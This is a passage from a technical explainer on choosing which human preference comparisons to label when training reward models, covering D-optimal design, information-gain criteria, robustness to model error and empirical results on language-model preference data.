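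They also warn against replacing the log-determinant with a trace, which is easier to compute. The trace of I⁻¹ times the new information is an upper bound on the log-determinant term, but it ignores overlap between queries because it adds up their separate scores. In the example, the trace gives (0, 2) a score of 1 and (2, 0) a score of 0.25, however many copies of (0, 2) the batch already contains. With the determinant, the two queries become equally valuable after three copies of (0, 2), which bring the information to diag(4, 4).

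### The one-bit limit

A comparison label can provide at most one bit of information, but the determinant formula can give a larger gain. If both answers are equally likely and the reward difference has variance v, the formula gives a gain of ½ log₂(1 + v/4), which reaches one bit at v = 12 and keeps rising with v. The table compares this formula with the exact expected information gain when the reward difference is Gaussian with mean zero.

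| Variance of the reward difference | Determinant formula (bits) | Exact gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 0.81 |

The formula treats the label as a numerical measurement of the reward difference with noise variance 4. Such a measurement could distinguish a difference of 5 from one of 20, but a person would almost certainly pick the same option in both cases.

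The error doesn't change the ranking of evenly balanced queries, because both columns rise with the variance, but it can change the ranking of queries with different probabilities. In the two-parameter example, the exact gains are 0.14 bits for (2, 0), 0.33 for (0, 2) and 0.47 for (0, 4). The ideal query is therefore (0, 4), although all three classical criteria rank (0, 2) first.

The mistake comes from treating p = 0.95 as known. The reward difference for (0, 4) has a mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 4, so the person might well prefer the other option. Averaged over the posterior, p is only 0.75. With a hundred times as much information, diag(400, 100), the estimate of p would be reliable, and (0, 2) would be the best query by either measure.

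Kirsch and Gal likewise say that, in general, using the prediction at a single θ instead of the average prediction may work once the posterior has narrowed, but probably not when there is little data. D-optimal design, like the Laplace approximation, is therefore least reliable when there are few labels.

### The best design depends on the unknown θ

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information from a query depends on p, which depends on θ, so we would need to know θ to find the best queries for learning it.

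The simplest solution is a local design, which uses the current estimate of θ as if it were correct. Suppose a model has a single weight, estimated at 2.4. The most informative feature difference is then 1. If the true weight is 7.2, people will give the same answer almost every time, and the query will provide 9% of the information of the best query. If the true weight is 0.8, the query will provide 31%.

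Another solution is to average the criterion over the prior. If the weights 0.8, 2.4 and 7.2 are equally likely, the feature difference with the highest average log-information is about 0.67. It provides 15%, 82% and 41% of the best possible information for the three weights. This improves the worst case compared with the local design, but loses some information if the estimate of 2.4 was right. It also takes more computation, because we must evaluate every design at many values of θ.

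With a sequential design, we choose some queries, use their labels to update the estimate of θ, and choose again. If the true weight is 7.2, the first few labels will all favor the same option, so the estimate will rise and the next query will use a smaller feature difference. Liu and colleagues describe active learning for reward models as sequential design. The first queries still depend on a guess at θ, so many experiments start with a random batch.

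These approaches are often combined. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013), in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, studied how to use attributes such as age and gender to choose whom to ask for a ranking of options, such as types of sushi. Their criterion starts as an average over the estimates that the data might produce. Because this average is hard to compute, they evaluate the criterion only at the most probable θ and update θ after each person's ranking, which produces a sequence of local designs. They also warn that D-optimality may be a poor choice when the goal is to rank the options correctly, since it doesn't give priority to near-ties.

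### Designs for ranked lists

Another option is to replace the factor that depends on θ with a lower bound that is the same for every query, as *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) does. The design then depends only on the features, so we can compute it before collecting any labels.

The information lost by treating p(1 − p) as constant depends on the range of rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that θ and the features have length at most 1. The reward difference between two answers is then at most 2, and p(1 − p) lies between 0.105 and 0.25, so treating it as constant loses little information. If reward differences can reach 6, p(1 − p) can fall to 0.0025, a hundredth of its maximum. Some comparisons with nearly certain outcomes would then count as much as evenly balanced ones, as in ED-PBRL.

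Their method, Dope (short for D-optimal preference elicitation), is for questions with several answers that a person ranks from best to worst. They assume that the person picks the best answer first, then the best of the rest, and so on, with the probability of each choice proportional to exp(reward). With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The method has four steps:

1. For each question i, form a matrix Aᵢ whose columns are the feature differences between all pairs of its answers. Five answers give ten columns.
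2. Find the probabilities π(i) that maximise log det Σᵢ π(i) AᵢAᵢᵀ. This problem is concave, like the relaxed choice of a batch.
3. Draw questions at random with these probabilities and ask people to rank the answers.
4. Fit θ to the rankings by maximum likelihood.

A D-optimal design of this kind is also G-optimal, meaning that it minimizes the largest prediction variance. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved this for single feature vectors, and Mukherjee and colleagues extend it to lists. For pairs, let M = Σᵢ π(i) xᵢxᵢᵀ. Increasing π(i) raises log det M at the rate xᵢᵀM⁻¹xᵢ, which is proportional to the variance of the predicted reward difference for query i. The average of these rates, weighted by π, always equals the number of features, d. If a query's rate were above d, asking it more often would increase the determinant, so no rate exceeds d at the D-optimal design. The largest rate is at least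 d under any design, so the D-optimal design makes it as small as possible.

The theorem also implies that some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions, however many are available. With 36 features, the limit is 666 questions.

Choosing questions at random can be much less efficient than D-optimal design. Suppose only one of 2,000 questions tests a particular feature. Random selection would include that question about once in every 2,000 labels, so the labels would provide almost no information about the feature. If the other 1,999 questions all measured the same feature difference, a D-optimal design would use the rare question for half of the labels.

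Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on 2,000 questions from each of two public datasets. Each question had five answers in Nectar and two in Anthropic's dataset. They compressed the text embeddings into 100 features for Nectar and 36 for Anthropic's dataset. On Nectar, Dope needed 150 rankings to match what the best alternative achieved with 500. On Anthropic's data, it needed 300 labels to match what the closest alternatives, including random selection, achieved with 1,000.

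These savings are larger than we should expect in practice. A linear model fitted to each dataset generated the rankings, so the linear assumption was correct by construction. With human annotators, some of the error would come from preferences that 36 features can't represent, and choosing better questions wouldn't remove it.

They also tried a more adaptive design and found no benefit when each question had two answers. This is consistent with the narrow range of p(1 − p) in their setting.

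### Choosing annotators

The same criterion can help decide which annotator to ask. In the annotator models that Liu and colleagues describe, each annotator has a number β that multiplies the reward difference, so the Fisher information is β²p(1 − p)xxᵀ.

When two answers are equally good, doubling an annotator's β quadruples the information their choice provides. For answers whose rewards differ by 4, an annotator with β = 1 provides 13 times as much information as one with β = 2. The more consistent annotator picks the better answer almost every time, so their choice reveals little about the size of the difference. The best annotator for one query may therefore be a poor one for another.

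*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses D-optimal design to choose the prompt, the answers and the annotator together. It allows an annotator's reliability to depend on the subject, and proves that its reward estimate becomes D-optimal as the number of labels grows. It also shows that choosing both conversations and annotators works better than choosing either alone.

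### Applying D-optimal design to the last layer

For a non-linear reward model, the most common shortcut is to apply the linear theory to the last layer. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), the published version of *Reviving The Classics*, tested this on language-model data. Its reward model passes a language model's embedding of the prompt and answer through three hidden layers of 64 units, then computes the reward as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's 64 outputs.

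They treat those 64 outputs as fixed features when they choose queries. They score each batch by the determinant of its Fisher information, computed with p from the current model, so the design is local. It is also sequential, because they retrain all layers of the small network after the labels arrive.

A past-aware version of the D-optimal score has also been tested. It adds the information from earlier labels to the Fisher information matrix before taking the determinant. Without this, many labels in a batch can go to directions that earlier batches already measured well. The past-aware score corresponds to the drop in posterior entropy when the posterior is Gaussian.

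### The gradient shortcut for batches

Because finding the best batch is NP-hard, Shen and colleagues approximate the search. They give every candidate query a weight of 1, calculate how fast the determinant changes with each weight, and select the queries with the largest rates of change.

If M is the total information in all the candidates, the rate for query i is proportional to

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀM⁻¹xᵢ

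Scoring the candidate queries requires one 64 × 64 matrix inverse and then a short calculation for each query. A query scores highly if its label is unpredictable and few other candidates measure the same thing.

The shortcut removes some redundancy, because near-copies of a query increase M and lower one another's scores. But it measures redundancy within the pool, not within the chosen batch. Suppose the pool has 200 identical queries about brevity and 50 about politeness, all with p = 0.5. Each brevity query scores 1/200 and each politeness query 1/50, so a batch of 50 would contain only politeness queries. It would provide no information about brevity, so the determinant of its information matrix would be zero, the lowest possible value.

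Shen and colleagues also describe a random version, which draws queries with probability proportional to their scores. It would choose about 25 of each kind in this example, which is the best mix. Real pools are more varied, so the deterministic version should do less badly on them than it does here.

### Eight selection rules compared

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules:

| Rule | What it selects |
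|---|---|
| Random | Any queries |
| Entropy | Queries with p closest to 0.5 |
| Maximum difference | Queries with the largest predicted difference in reward |
| Design matrix | The largest determinant of Σ xxᵀ, ignoring p |
| Coreset | Queries whose labels should give nearly the same model as labelling the whole pool |
| BatchBALD | The largest joint information gain, estimated from samples of θ |
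| D-optimal | The largest determinant of Σ p(1 − p)xxᵀ |
| Past-aware D-optimal | The same, with information from earlier labels added |

The first test of the rules used a two-dimensional problem where the reward had two separate peaks. In each round, each rule could choose 200 comparisons among 1,000 points. The D-optimal rule chose varied points and often compared many of them with the same one. Entropy sampling mostly compared points with similar rewards, while maximum difference repeatedly compared extreme points with many others.

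The main experiments used embeddings from three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, and two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, sampled 20,000 candidate pairs, and had existing reward models, rather than people, label 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 of them.

They tested the learned reward models on 2,000 new prompts with 500 answers each. They measured how closely the learned model's ranking of the 500 answers matched the ranking by the reward model that provided the labels, and how highly that reward model scored the learned model's top-ranked answer. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

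The two D-optimal rules produced better reward models from the same number of labels than the other six, and their results varied less between runs. This held for all three language models, both datasets and all four batch sizes. Doubling the number of prompts per round or the width of the network made little difference. The published results are learning curves and do not include an overall percentage of labels saved.

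The design-matrix rule differs from D-optimal design only in leaving out p(1 − p), so its weaker results suggest that the predictability of the labels matters, even when a rough model has to estimate it. Entropy sampling uses only the predictability of the labels and also did worse, so varied features matter too.

The D-optimal rules worked better with smaller batches, as we would expect of local designs, because smaller batches update the estimate of p more often. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so frequent updates are practical. The other rules showed no clear trend with batch size.

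Allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts improved most results, especially for entropy sampling, but the D-optimal rules still did best. Simulated labels may exaggerate the benefit of these comparisons, because a reward model can score any two answers on the same scale, while a person may find it hard to compare a news summary with advice about a lease.

### Why D-optimal design beat BatchBALD

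Surprisingly, the rougher last-layer approximation did better than BatchBALD, which estimates the information gain of a batch directly. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because the two methods treat the earlier layers differently. In the last-layer method, these layers act like settings of the prior for the last layer's weights, and training fits them to the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. BatchBALD needs a prior for the earlier layers as well, and a poor choice can distort its scores.

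This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. BatchBALD's limited number of posterior samples could also explain the result, since sampling error can largely determine its later choices in a batch of 125 or more. The D-optimal score doesn't use samples, so it avoids this error. A test with much smaller batches or many more samples could help separate the two explanations.

Shen and colleagues also conjecture that the last-layer method works because reward is already close to linear in language model embeddings. If so, the method may do worse with a network trained from scratch.

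### The price of fixed features

Fixing the features makes the Fisher information easy to compute, but the selection rule then measures only information about the last layer. Kirsch and Gal note that these methods leave out feature learning, arguably the greatest strength of deep networks. They expect the methods to be most useful for large pretrained models that need only fine-tuning.

Suppose that a reward network's last-layer features currently depend on an answer's length but not its politeness. A polite answer and a rude answer of the same length then have identical features, so a query comparing them has zero feature difference and no Fisher information for the last layer. A person's choice between them could show that the network should use politeness, but a D-optimal rule would never select this query.

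Using the gradient of the whole network can solve this problem. The weight that connects politeness to the first hidden layer may be zero, but the reward would usually change if that weight changed, so the query has a non-zero gradient difference. Stanford's slides extend D-optimal design to non-linear models by using these gradients in place of x. Lin and colleagues developed ActiveDPO partly because they considered a linear reward too restrictive, but the gradients are so large that they had to compress them.

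Retraining reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the earlier layers of the small network learned from every batch, but only from labels chosen to inform the last layer. Retraining also changes the features, so the past-aware rule has to recompute the Fisher information from all earlier queries. A direction that was well measured in the old features may not correspond to any direction in the new ones.

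*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* shows how fixed features can limit the benefit of better queries. It tests the same D-optimal rules on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. It compresses fixed text embeddings to two features and combines a small number of human labels with labels from 17 language-model judges.

| Rule | Regret (× 10⁻³) | Accuracy on human choices |
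|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Past-aware D-optimal | 2.46 | 58.19% |

Regret measures how much worse a system would do with the learned reward than with a reference reward fitted to separate human data. Compared with random selection, D-optimal design halved the regret but did not improve accuracy on human choices. The paper's own method, which corrects for the judges' biases, reached only 58.27% accuracy. This is probably because better queries can improve the weights of the two features but can't add information that the features leave out.

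The paper's method depends on a learned representation of the judges' biases, and errors in that representation can change which design is best. In a simulation with 960 new labels from the judge, a simpler design did better when there was little earlier data for learning the representation. The two designs did about equally well with 960 earlier examples, and the more complex one did better with 1,920.

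Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers have not fully studied how good these local approximations are for deep reward models.

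## Uncertainty about parameters and uncertainty about decisions

Expected information gain, even if computed exactly, would score a query by what its label reveals about θ, and D-optimal design has the same aim. People usually want a reward model to tell them which of two answers is better, how someone will label a future pair, or which answer to send, and they seldom need θ itself. A label can reveal a lot about θ but very little about any of these.

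### Preferences that are already settled

Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun make this objection in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Their goal is to predict which option people prefer in every pair, so only the sign of each reward difference matters. Once the confidence interval for a difference excludes zero, the sign is settled, and narrowing the interval further doesn't change the prediction.

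The table compares two queries whose reward differences have Gaussian posteriors. The intervals extend two standard deviations either side of the estimate.

| | Lopsided pair | Close pair |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward difference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.25 |
| Interval | 1 to 5 | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| Chance that the predicted preference is wrong | 0.1% | 21% |
| Determinant formula (bits) | 0.032 | 0.011 |
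| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.041 | 0.011 |

Both the determinant formula and the exact information gain rank the lopsided pair higher, because we learn more from its label about the size of a difference whose sign we already know.

Zhao and Jun's criterion divides the width of each interval by its distance from a tie. Let wᵢ be the share of the labels that goes to query i, and let M(w) = Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ be the Fisher information per label. They choose the shares that minimise

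max over i of √(xᵢᵀM(w)⁻¹xᵢ) / |θ · xᵢ|

G-optimal design minimises only the numerator of this ratio. The width of the intervals is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so the number of labels needed to settle every preference grows with the square of the ratio.

The best queries are sometimes ones where we already know which response the person prefers. Suppose a person values brevity and politeness about equally, with both weights near 1, and we do not know which of two responses they prefer when one has 0.1 units more brevity and the other has 0.1 units more politeness. The label for this pair is almost a coin toss. We could learn which weight is larger with about a twentieth as many labels by using some pairs that differ only by a full unit of brevity and others that differ only by a full unit of politeness, even though we already know that the person prefers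 the briefer or more polite response. A query whose preferred response we already know is therefore wasted only if its label does not help us determine the preferred response in another query.

Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler greedy rule, which picks the query with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − |estimated reward difference|

This is 0.3 for the close pair and −1 for the lopsided one. To illustrate the saving, suppose that each query measures one of 100 weights, of which 99 equal 1 and the last equals 0.1. A rule that always asks about the widest interval spreads its labels almost evenly, so every query gets as many labels as the hardest one needs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that takes on the order of 10,000 labels, compared with 200 for the greedy rule.

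### What the guarantee covers

The main guarantee is for a longer algorithm that approximates the ideal shares in rounds. With high probability, this algorithm returns a model that correctly predicts the preferred option for every query in the pool. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any such algorithm needs. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a fixed constant, the leading term of their algorithm's label count is at most 1/(8σ(B)(1 − σ(B))) times this bound, where B is the largest true reward difference. This factor is 1.2 for B = 2 and 51 for B = 6.

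The proof assumes a linear reward, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model with a single θ, and no exact ties. The algorithm also requires a lower bound on p(1 − p) in advance. Its confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of queries did not depend on earlier labels, so at the end it repeats all the chosen queries and fits the model only to the new answers.

The other terms in the bound can be enormous. For 100 queries, 15 features, reward differences of up to 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for the warm-up phase gives more than six million labels. Zhao and Jun tested a problem of this size using a practical version with 75. The bound is more useful as evidence that the criterion should include distance from a tie than as a guide to how many labels to collect.

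They tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a linear reward on fixed features from Gemma 2. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted held-out human choices more accurately than random selection, D-optimal design and three other rules. They then used each learned model to pick the best of eight answers to 1,000 new prompts, and scored the picks with two larger reward models. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives under both larger models, but its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller leads, and some of the leads had confidence intervals that included zero.

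On artificial data with 60 easy pairs and 40 near-ties, the practical version of the longer algorithm settled more preferences than the same five rules. This test used up to 20,000 labels for 100 queries, so it is most relevant when we can ask the same question hundreds of times. Picking the pairs closest to a tie did much worse than every other method, because the near-ties all measured the same combination of weights.

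It is also debatable whether every preference is worth settling. The number of labels needed to settle a pair directly is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)Δ²), where Δ is the reward difference. Settling a pair with Δ = 0.05 takes about 670 times as many labels as settling one with Δ = 2, yet choosing the worse answer lowers the reward by only 0.05. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) instead uses regret, the average reward lost by following the learned policy rather than the best one available. Getting the near-tie wrong adds little to regret. Zhao and Jun object that such measures depend only on the answer chosen, so a model that finds the best of three answers but ranks the other two in the wrong order gets a perfect score.

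### Targeting predictions

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose expected predictive information gain (EPIG) as a replacement for BALD. It measures how much the label of query q would reveal about the label y* of another query q*, drawn at random from those the model will later have to predict:

EPIG(q) = E_q* [ H[y* | q*] − Σ_y p(y | q) H[y* | q*, y, q] ]

For example, suppose a reader's weights on brevity and politeness are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 (likes it) or −1 (dislikes it). A query about one unit of brevity and a query about one unit of politeness each provide 0.16 bits about θ. If all future queries concern one unit of brevity, the brevity query provides 0.033 bits about the next label, and the politeness query provides none.

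*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to David MacKay in 1992. The paper also examines a variant that subtracts from the information about θ whatever would remain unknown after labelling a given set of test inputs.

In Bickford Smith and colleagues' experiments, EPIG matched or beat BALD on three standard classification datasets with two kinds of model. Its lead was largest in a task where the model had to tell handwritten ones from sevens, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG still did well when they used the pool as a stand-in for future inputs. None of these tests involved preferences. For a reward model, we could draw the target queries from real users' prompts and the current language model's answers, although training on the reward will change those answers.

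### Targeting actions

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to medical decisions. Patients weigh benefits and risks differently, so the researchers learn a preference rule from comparisons between outcome profiles and use it to decide who should get a treatment. Their criterion picks the comparison that most reduces uncertainty about the treatment effect and the best policy, instead of about the preference rule. On partly simulated data from a Parkinson's disease cohort with 13 clinical outcomes, this criterion gave lower regret than existing criteria with the same number of queries.

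Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026), in *ACTION-BED*, start from the loss that a later action will incur. They train two networks together. A design policy π_d chooses each query from the answers so far, and an action policy π_a turns the complete record h of queries and answers into an action. Training minimises

E[ℓ(π_a(h), θ)]

where ℓ is the loss, and the average runs over values of θ drawn from the prior and simulated answers. If the task is to pick an answer, for example, ℓ could be the reward lost by not picking the best one.

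Unlike information gain, this loss contains no logarithm of an average, so training needs neither a posterior nor the probability of the data. If the loss is squared error, the action policy only has to learn the posterior mean. Rossa and colleagues report that their designs often had a higher information gain than those of earlier methods, even when the designs were trained for a different loss.

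Like other learned policies, Action-BED's are limited by how closely the simulated people they train on resemble real people. Training also relies on gradients through the simulated answers, so it would need some changes to handle choices between two options from a fixed pool.

### Targeting rankings

Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, study teachers who rank students' essays by comparing two at a time. Each essay has its own score, which makes the model linear, and they use Pólya-Gamma sampling for the posterior. They propose three rules, each of which picks the pair with the largest expected value of one of the following:

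- the change in the current ranking
- the fall in the entropy of the essays' ranks
- the rise in separation, which is 1 minus the average variance of the scores divided by the variance of their means

To score a pair exactly, we would need a new posterior for each possible answer. With 20 essays there are 190 pairs, so each round would take 380 runs of the sampler. Jayasinghe and colleagues use a formula instead. If the current score difference has mean m and variance v, and the first essay wins, let s² = v + 8/π, u = m/s and β = φ(u)/Φ(u), where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative normal curve. The new covariance is then

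V′ = V − (β(β + u)/s²)(Vx)(Vx)ᵀ

and the mean moves by (β/s)Vx. For the one-weight example from the Laplace approximation, this gives a mean of 0.42 and a variance of 0.82, while the exact values are 0.41 and 0.83.

They compared these rules with random selection, selection without repeats, and pairwise entropy, which picks the pair whose order is most uncertain. The simulations covered 5 to 25 essays, up to 30 comparisons per essay and five noise levels. Pairwise entropy recovered the ranking best at every noise level except the highest, where the separation rule did better. They suggest that when answers are very noisy, pairwise entropy keeps selecting pairs whose answers provide little information.

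The difference was small in absolute terms. With ten essays and 100 comparisons at the highest noise level, the typical ranking had three of the 45 pairs in the wrong order with the separation rule and four with pairwise entropy. Pairwise entropy was still better at recovering the probability of each possible rank, so the best rule depended on the measure of success as well as the noise. The rule based on the entropy of the ranks did worst at the second-highest noise level, even though it uses one-step lookahead. None of the six rules used information gain about θ, so the study does not show that targeting the ranking is better than targeting the parameters.

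### Which rules take less computation

For a single comparison, only two of these rules take less computation than information gain about θ. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule needs one matrix inverse per round and a short calculation for each query, with no samples of θ. The calculation is this simple because the model is linear, and a last-layer D-optimal rule takes about as much work. Pairwise entropy is just as simple to compute when the posterior is Gaussian.

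EPIG takes more computation than information gain about θ because it pairs every candidate with every target query. With K samples of θ and M targets, it takes on the order of M × K operations per candidate instead of K. For 45,000 candidates, 1,000 samples and 100 targets, that is a few billion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in seconds. The only additional answers the reward model has to score are those for the target queries. For Gaussian processes with numerical answers, *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) uses a simpler form, since the new predictive variance does not depend on the answer.

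The rank-based rules are also slower, because they update the posterior twice for every pair. Action-BED avoids the nested average, but information gain about θ already reduces to an ordinary average when there are only two possible answers. Action-BED's advantage is in planning long sequences, and it requires training first.

### The case for learning θ anyway

Houlsby and colleagues argue for information gain on the grounds that the later loss may be unknown. This still applies to reward models, because the same model may be used to rank answers, train a language model and filter data. The labels affect all of these uses only through θ, so a label cannot provide more information about a future prediction than it provides about θ. A query with almost no information gain is therefore a poor choice for any of these uses.

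Rossa and colleagues make this argument precise by proving that every loss corresponds to some measure of uncertainty, and that information gain corresponds to the logarithmic loss, for which the action is reporting a probability distribution over θ. Reporting a distribution is a sensible goal for someone who will pass the results on to others with different purposes.

The size of a reward difference can matter even when its sign is settled. In direct preference optimization, the reward is a multiple of log(π/π₀). If that multiple is 1, training multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the other's by 2.7 for a reward difference of 1, and by 148 for a difference of 5. The lopsided pair in the first table has an interval from 1 to 5, so its ranking is settled, but how strongly training should favor the better answer is still very uncertain.

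Maximizing information about θ is a less effective hedge for a neural network with a large pool, because BALD tends to pick obscure inputs. In that case, EPIG with a broad set of target queries is a reasonable compromise.

### When the model is wrong

All these rules assume that some value of θ describes people correctly. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that active learning uses the model both to choose the data and to learn from them, so a wrong model can do harm at both steps.

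One of their test problems has the true function 1 + 2x − 0.5x² and a model that can only fit a straight line. Suppose x is an answer's length on a scale from 0 to 4, the function gives its reward, and people state rewards as numbers. The reward peaks at medium length. For a straight line, the most informative answers are the shortest and the longest, and both have a reward of 1. The fitted line is therefore flat at 1, and its mean squared error over all lengths is 2.13. Fitting to answers of random length would give a flat line at 2.33, with an error of 0.36. The error is six times larger with the informative queries than with random ones, and extra labels do not reduce it.

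Tang and colleagues divide the error into three parts. If f* is the true function, f̄ the best one the model can represent and f̂ the one it learned, then

E(f̂ − f*)² = E(f̄ − f*)² + E(f̂ − f̄)² + 2E(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

In the example, the first part is 0.36, the second is 1.78 and the third is zero. In non-linear models, the third part can increase the error or cancel some of it. The error also has a proven upper bound, which is proportional to the largest ratio between how often an input occurs in use and how often the rule selects it. Drawing some queries at random from the intended use can limit this ratio. If 20% of the queries are drawn this way, the ratio cannot exceed 5.

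Fixed features cause this kind of error in reward models, and so does the assumption of a single annotator. Suppose half of the annotators prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, equally strongly. The labels for a pair that differs only in length will split evenly, and the fitted reward will not depend on length, as if no annotator cared about it. Once Zhao and Jun's greedy rule had settled the other pairs, it would keep selecting this one, because the interval would still include zero. A rule that maximizes information gain would switch to other pairs, because after 100 labels for a one-unit difference, another label would provide less than 0.01 bits.

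The noise model can also be wrong. Merker and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry model usually assumes people respond only to the total reward, regardless of which features they pay attention to. Their model uses a separate number for each feature in each query to set how strongly that feature influences the answer. Random mistakes may be less harmful. In Jayasinghe and colleagues' simulations with ten essays and moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with coin tosses left the typical ranking error unchanged.

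Adaptive selection can also leave pairs uncompared and make a ranking look more reliable than it is. With 15 essays and 450 comparisons, selecting queries by pairwise entropy left about half of the 105 pairs uncompared. Jayasinghe and colleagues' proof that the ranking converges requires every pair to keep being selected, so they tried choosing 20% of the queries at random. This raised coverage from 49% to 72% of pairs but did not improve the rankings, probably because the simulated judges roughly followed the model. They also cite Tom Bramley's warning that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability scores that examiners use to check a ranking. Checking the ranking against a separate set of randomly chosen queries is a fairer test.

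### Robust criteria

Tang and colleagues multiply the information gain by a factor that favors queries similar to those the model will be used on. A second version adds another factor that favors queries where the model's errors are likely to cancel. This version had the lowest error in all three simulated problems (curve fitting, locating a sound source and timing blood samples). In two of them, it chose the least representative data of any method, so similarity to the intended use cannot fully explain its low error. Both versions have settings to tune, and neither has been tested on preferences.

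Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, look for the query with the best worst case. They let an imaginary opponent change the joint distribution of parameters and answers, but only within a fixed distance of the assumed one. For a comparison with two answers, the worst-case gain is

(α/(α − 1)) log₂ Σ_y (E_θ p(y | θ, q)^α)^(1/α)

where α lies between 0 and 1, and lower values mean less trust in the model. The matching update raises the likelihood to the power α. With α = 0.5, a label that would have raised the probability of θ = +1 from 0.5 to 0.73 raises it only to 0.62.

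For the queries in the earlier table of three reward functions, setting α = 0.5 reduces the gain from 0.84 to 0.63 bits for query D, from 0.35 to 0.21 for A, and from 0.015 to 0.008 for C. The ranking stays the same, so the main effect here is slower learning. We also have to choose α before seeing any data.

In *Beyond Expected Information Gain*, Wu, Liang and Yang (2026) replace the entropy drop with other measures of how far the posterior moves from the prior. One is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. They prove that, under suitable conditions, small errors in the likelihood or prior change these scores only slightly, and show that estimates based on ratios of probabilities can depend almost entirely on a few rare samples. Dependence on rare samples is a smaller problem for pairwise comparisons, where expected information gain depends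 only on the entropy of two-way choices. Distances between parameters also have a drawback for neural networks, because two distant settings of the weights can define the same reward function.

None of these criteria can add a feature that the model lacks, such as politeness in the earlier last-layer example. Random queries will sometimes compare answers that differ in that feature, and engineers can use a pattern in the model's mistakes on these queries to work out what to add.

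## Whether selected queries beat random ones for language models

Random selection needs no posterior and almost no computation, so a selection rule is only worth using if the reward model learns more from the same number of labels. Shen and colleagues' D-optimal rules beat random selection with simulated labels and a small network on top of a language model's embeddings. In Zhou and Biyik's robot experiments, the advantage depended on the approximate posterior and disappeared when crowd workers gave the labels. Results from experiments with larger language models conflict even more.

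### Human comparisons of summaries

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested three ways of selecting queries and found that none led to significantly better accuracy than random selection. They used existing human-labelled comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their ensemble consisted of copies of one language model with 417 million parameters, each with a new final layer and its own resampled data. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one with the highest score, up to a total of 4,096 labels. The score was the ensemble's disagreement, the uncertainty of the predicted label, or the reward predicted by a randomly chosen member of the ensemble.

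To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and used it as an artificial annotator whose preference probabilities they knew exactly. The ensemble's disagreement predicted its errors poorly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspect the networks were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used the same human labels and found that selecting queries helped. They kept a language model with 7 billion parameters frozen and trained an ensemble of small networks on its features. They also identified a second problem, redundancy. They selected 320 comparisons at a time from a pool of 92,000, which had only about 14,000 different prompts. When they selected by expected information gain alone, about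 30% of the prompts in a typical batch were repeats.

Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term that favors unfamiliar prompts:

score(q) = EIG(q) + 0.01 × [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)]

Here x is the prompt, and D(x) is twice the distance from x to its 13th-nearest neighbour among all the prompts, so D(x) is large where prompts are sparse. The term n(x) is the number of prompts already selected within that neighbourhood, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. Selecting one nearby prompt lowers the score by 0.01, a second by another 0.005, and a third by another 0.0033. Only n(x) changes as the batch fills, so this score takes far less computation than BatchBALD's joint score.

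BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict human choices about Reddit summaries equally well, and 68% fewer for summaries of news articles, which were not in the training pool. Selecting by information gain alone was no better than random on Reddit but helped on news. Removing either part of the score made the results worse, as did replacing information gain with the entropy of the predicted label. The reduction in labels on Reddit was about the same with frozen models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

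This is the strongest evidence for selection with human labels, but the saving doesn't count all the labels the experiment used. Melo and colleagues used another 33,083 labelled comparisons to decide when to stop training and to tune the method, which is more than the roughly 24,000 BAL-PM selected.

### Choosing between answers from 30 models

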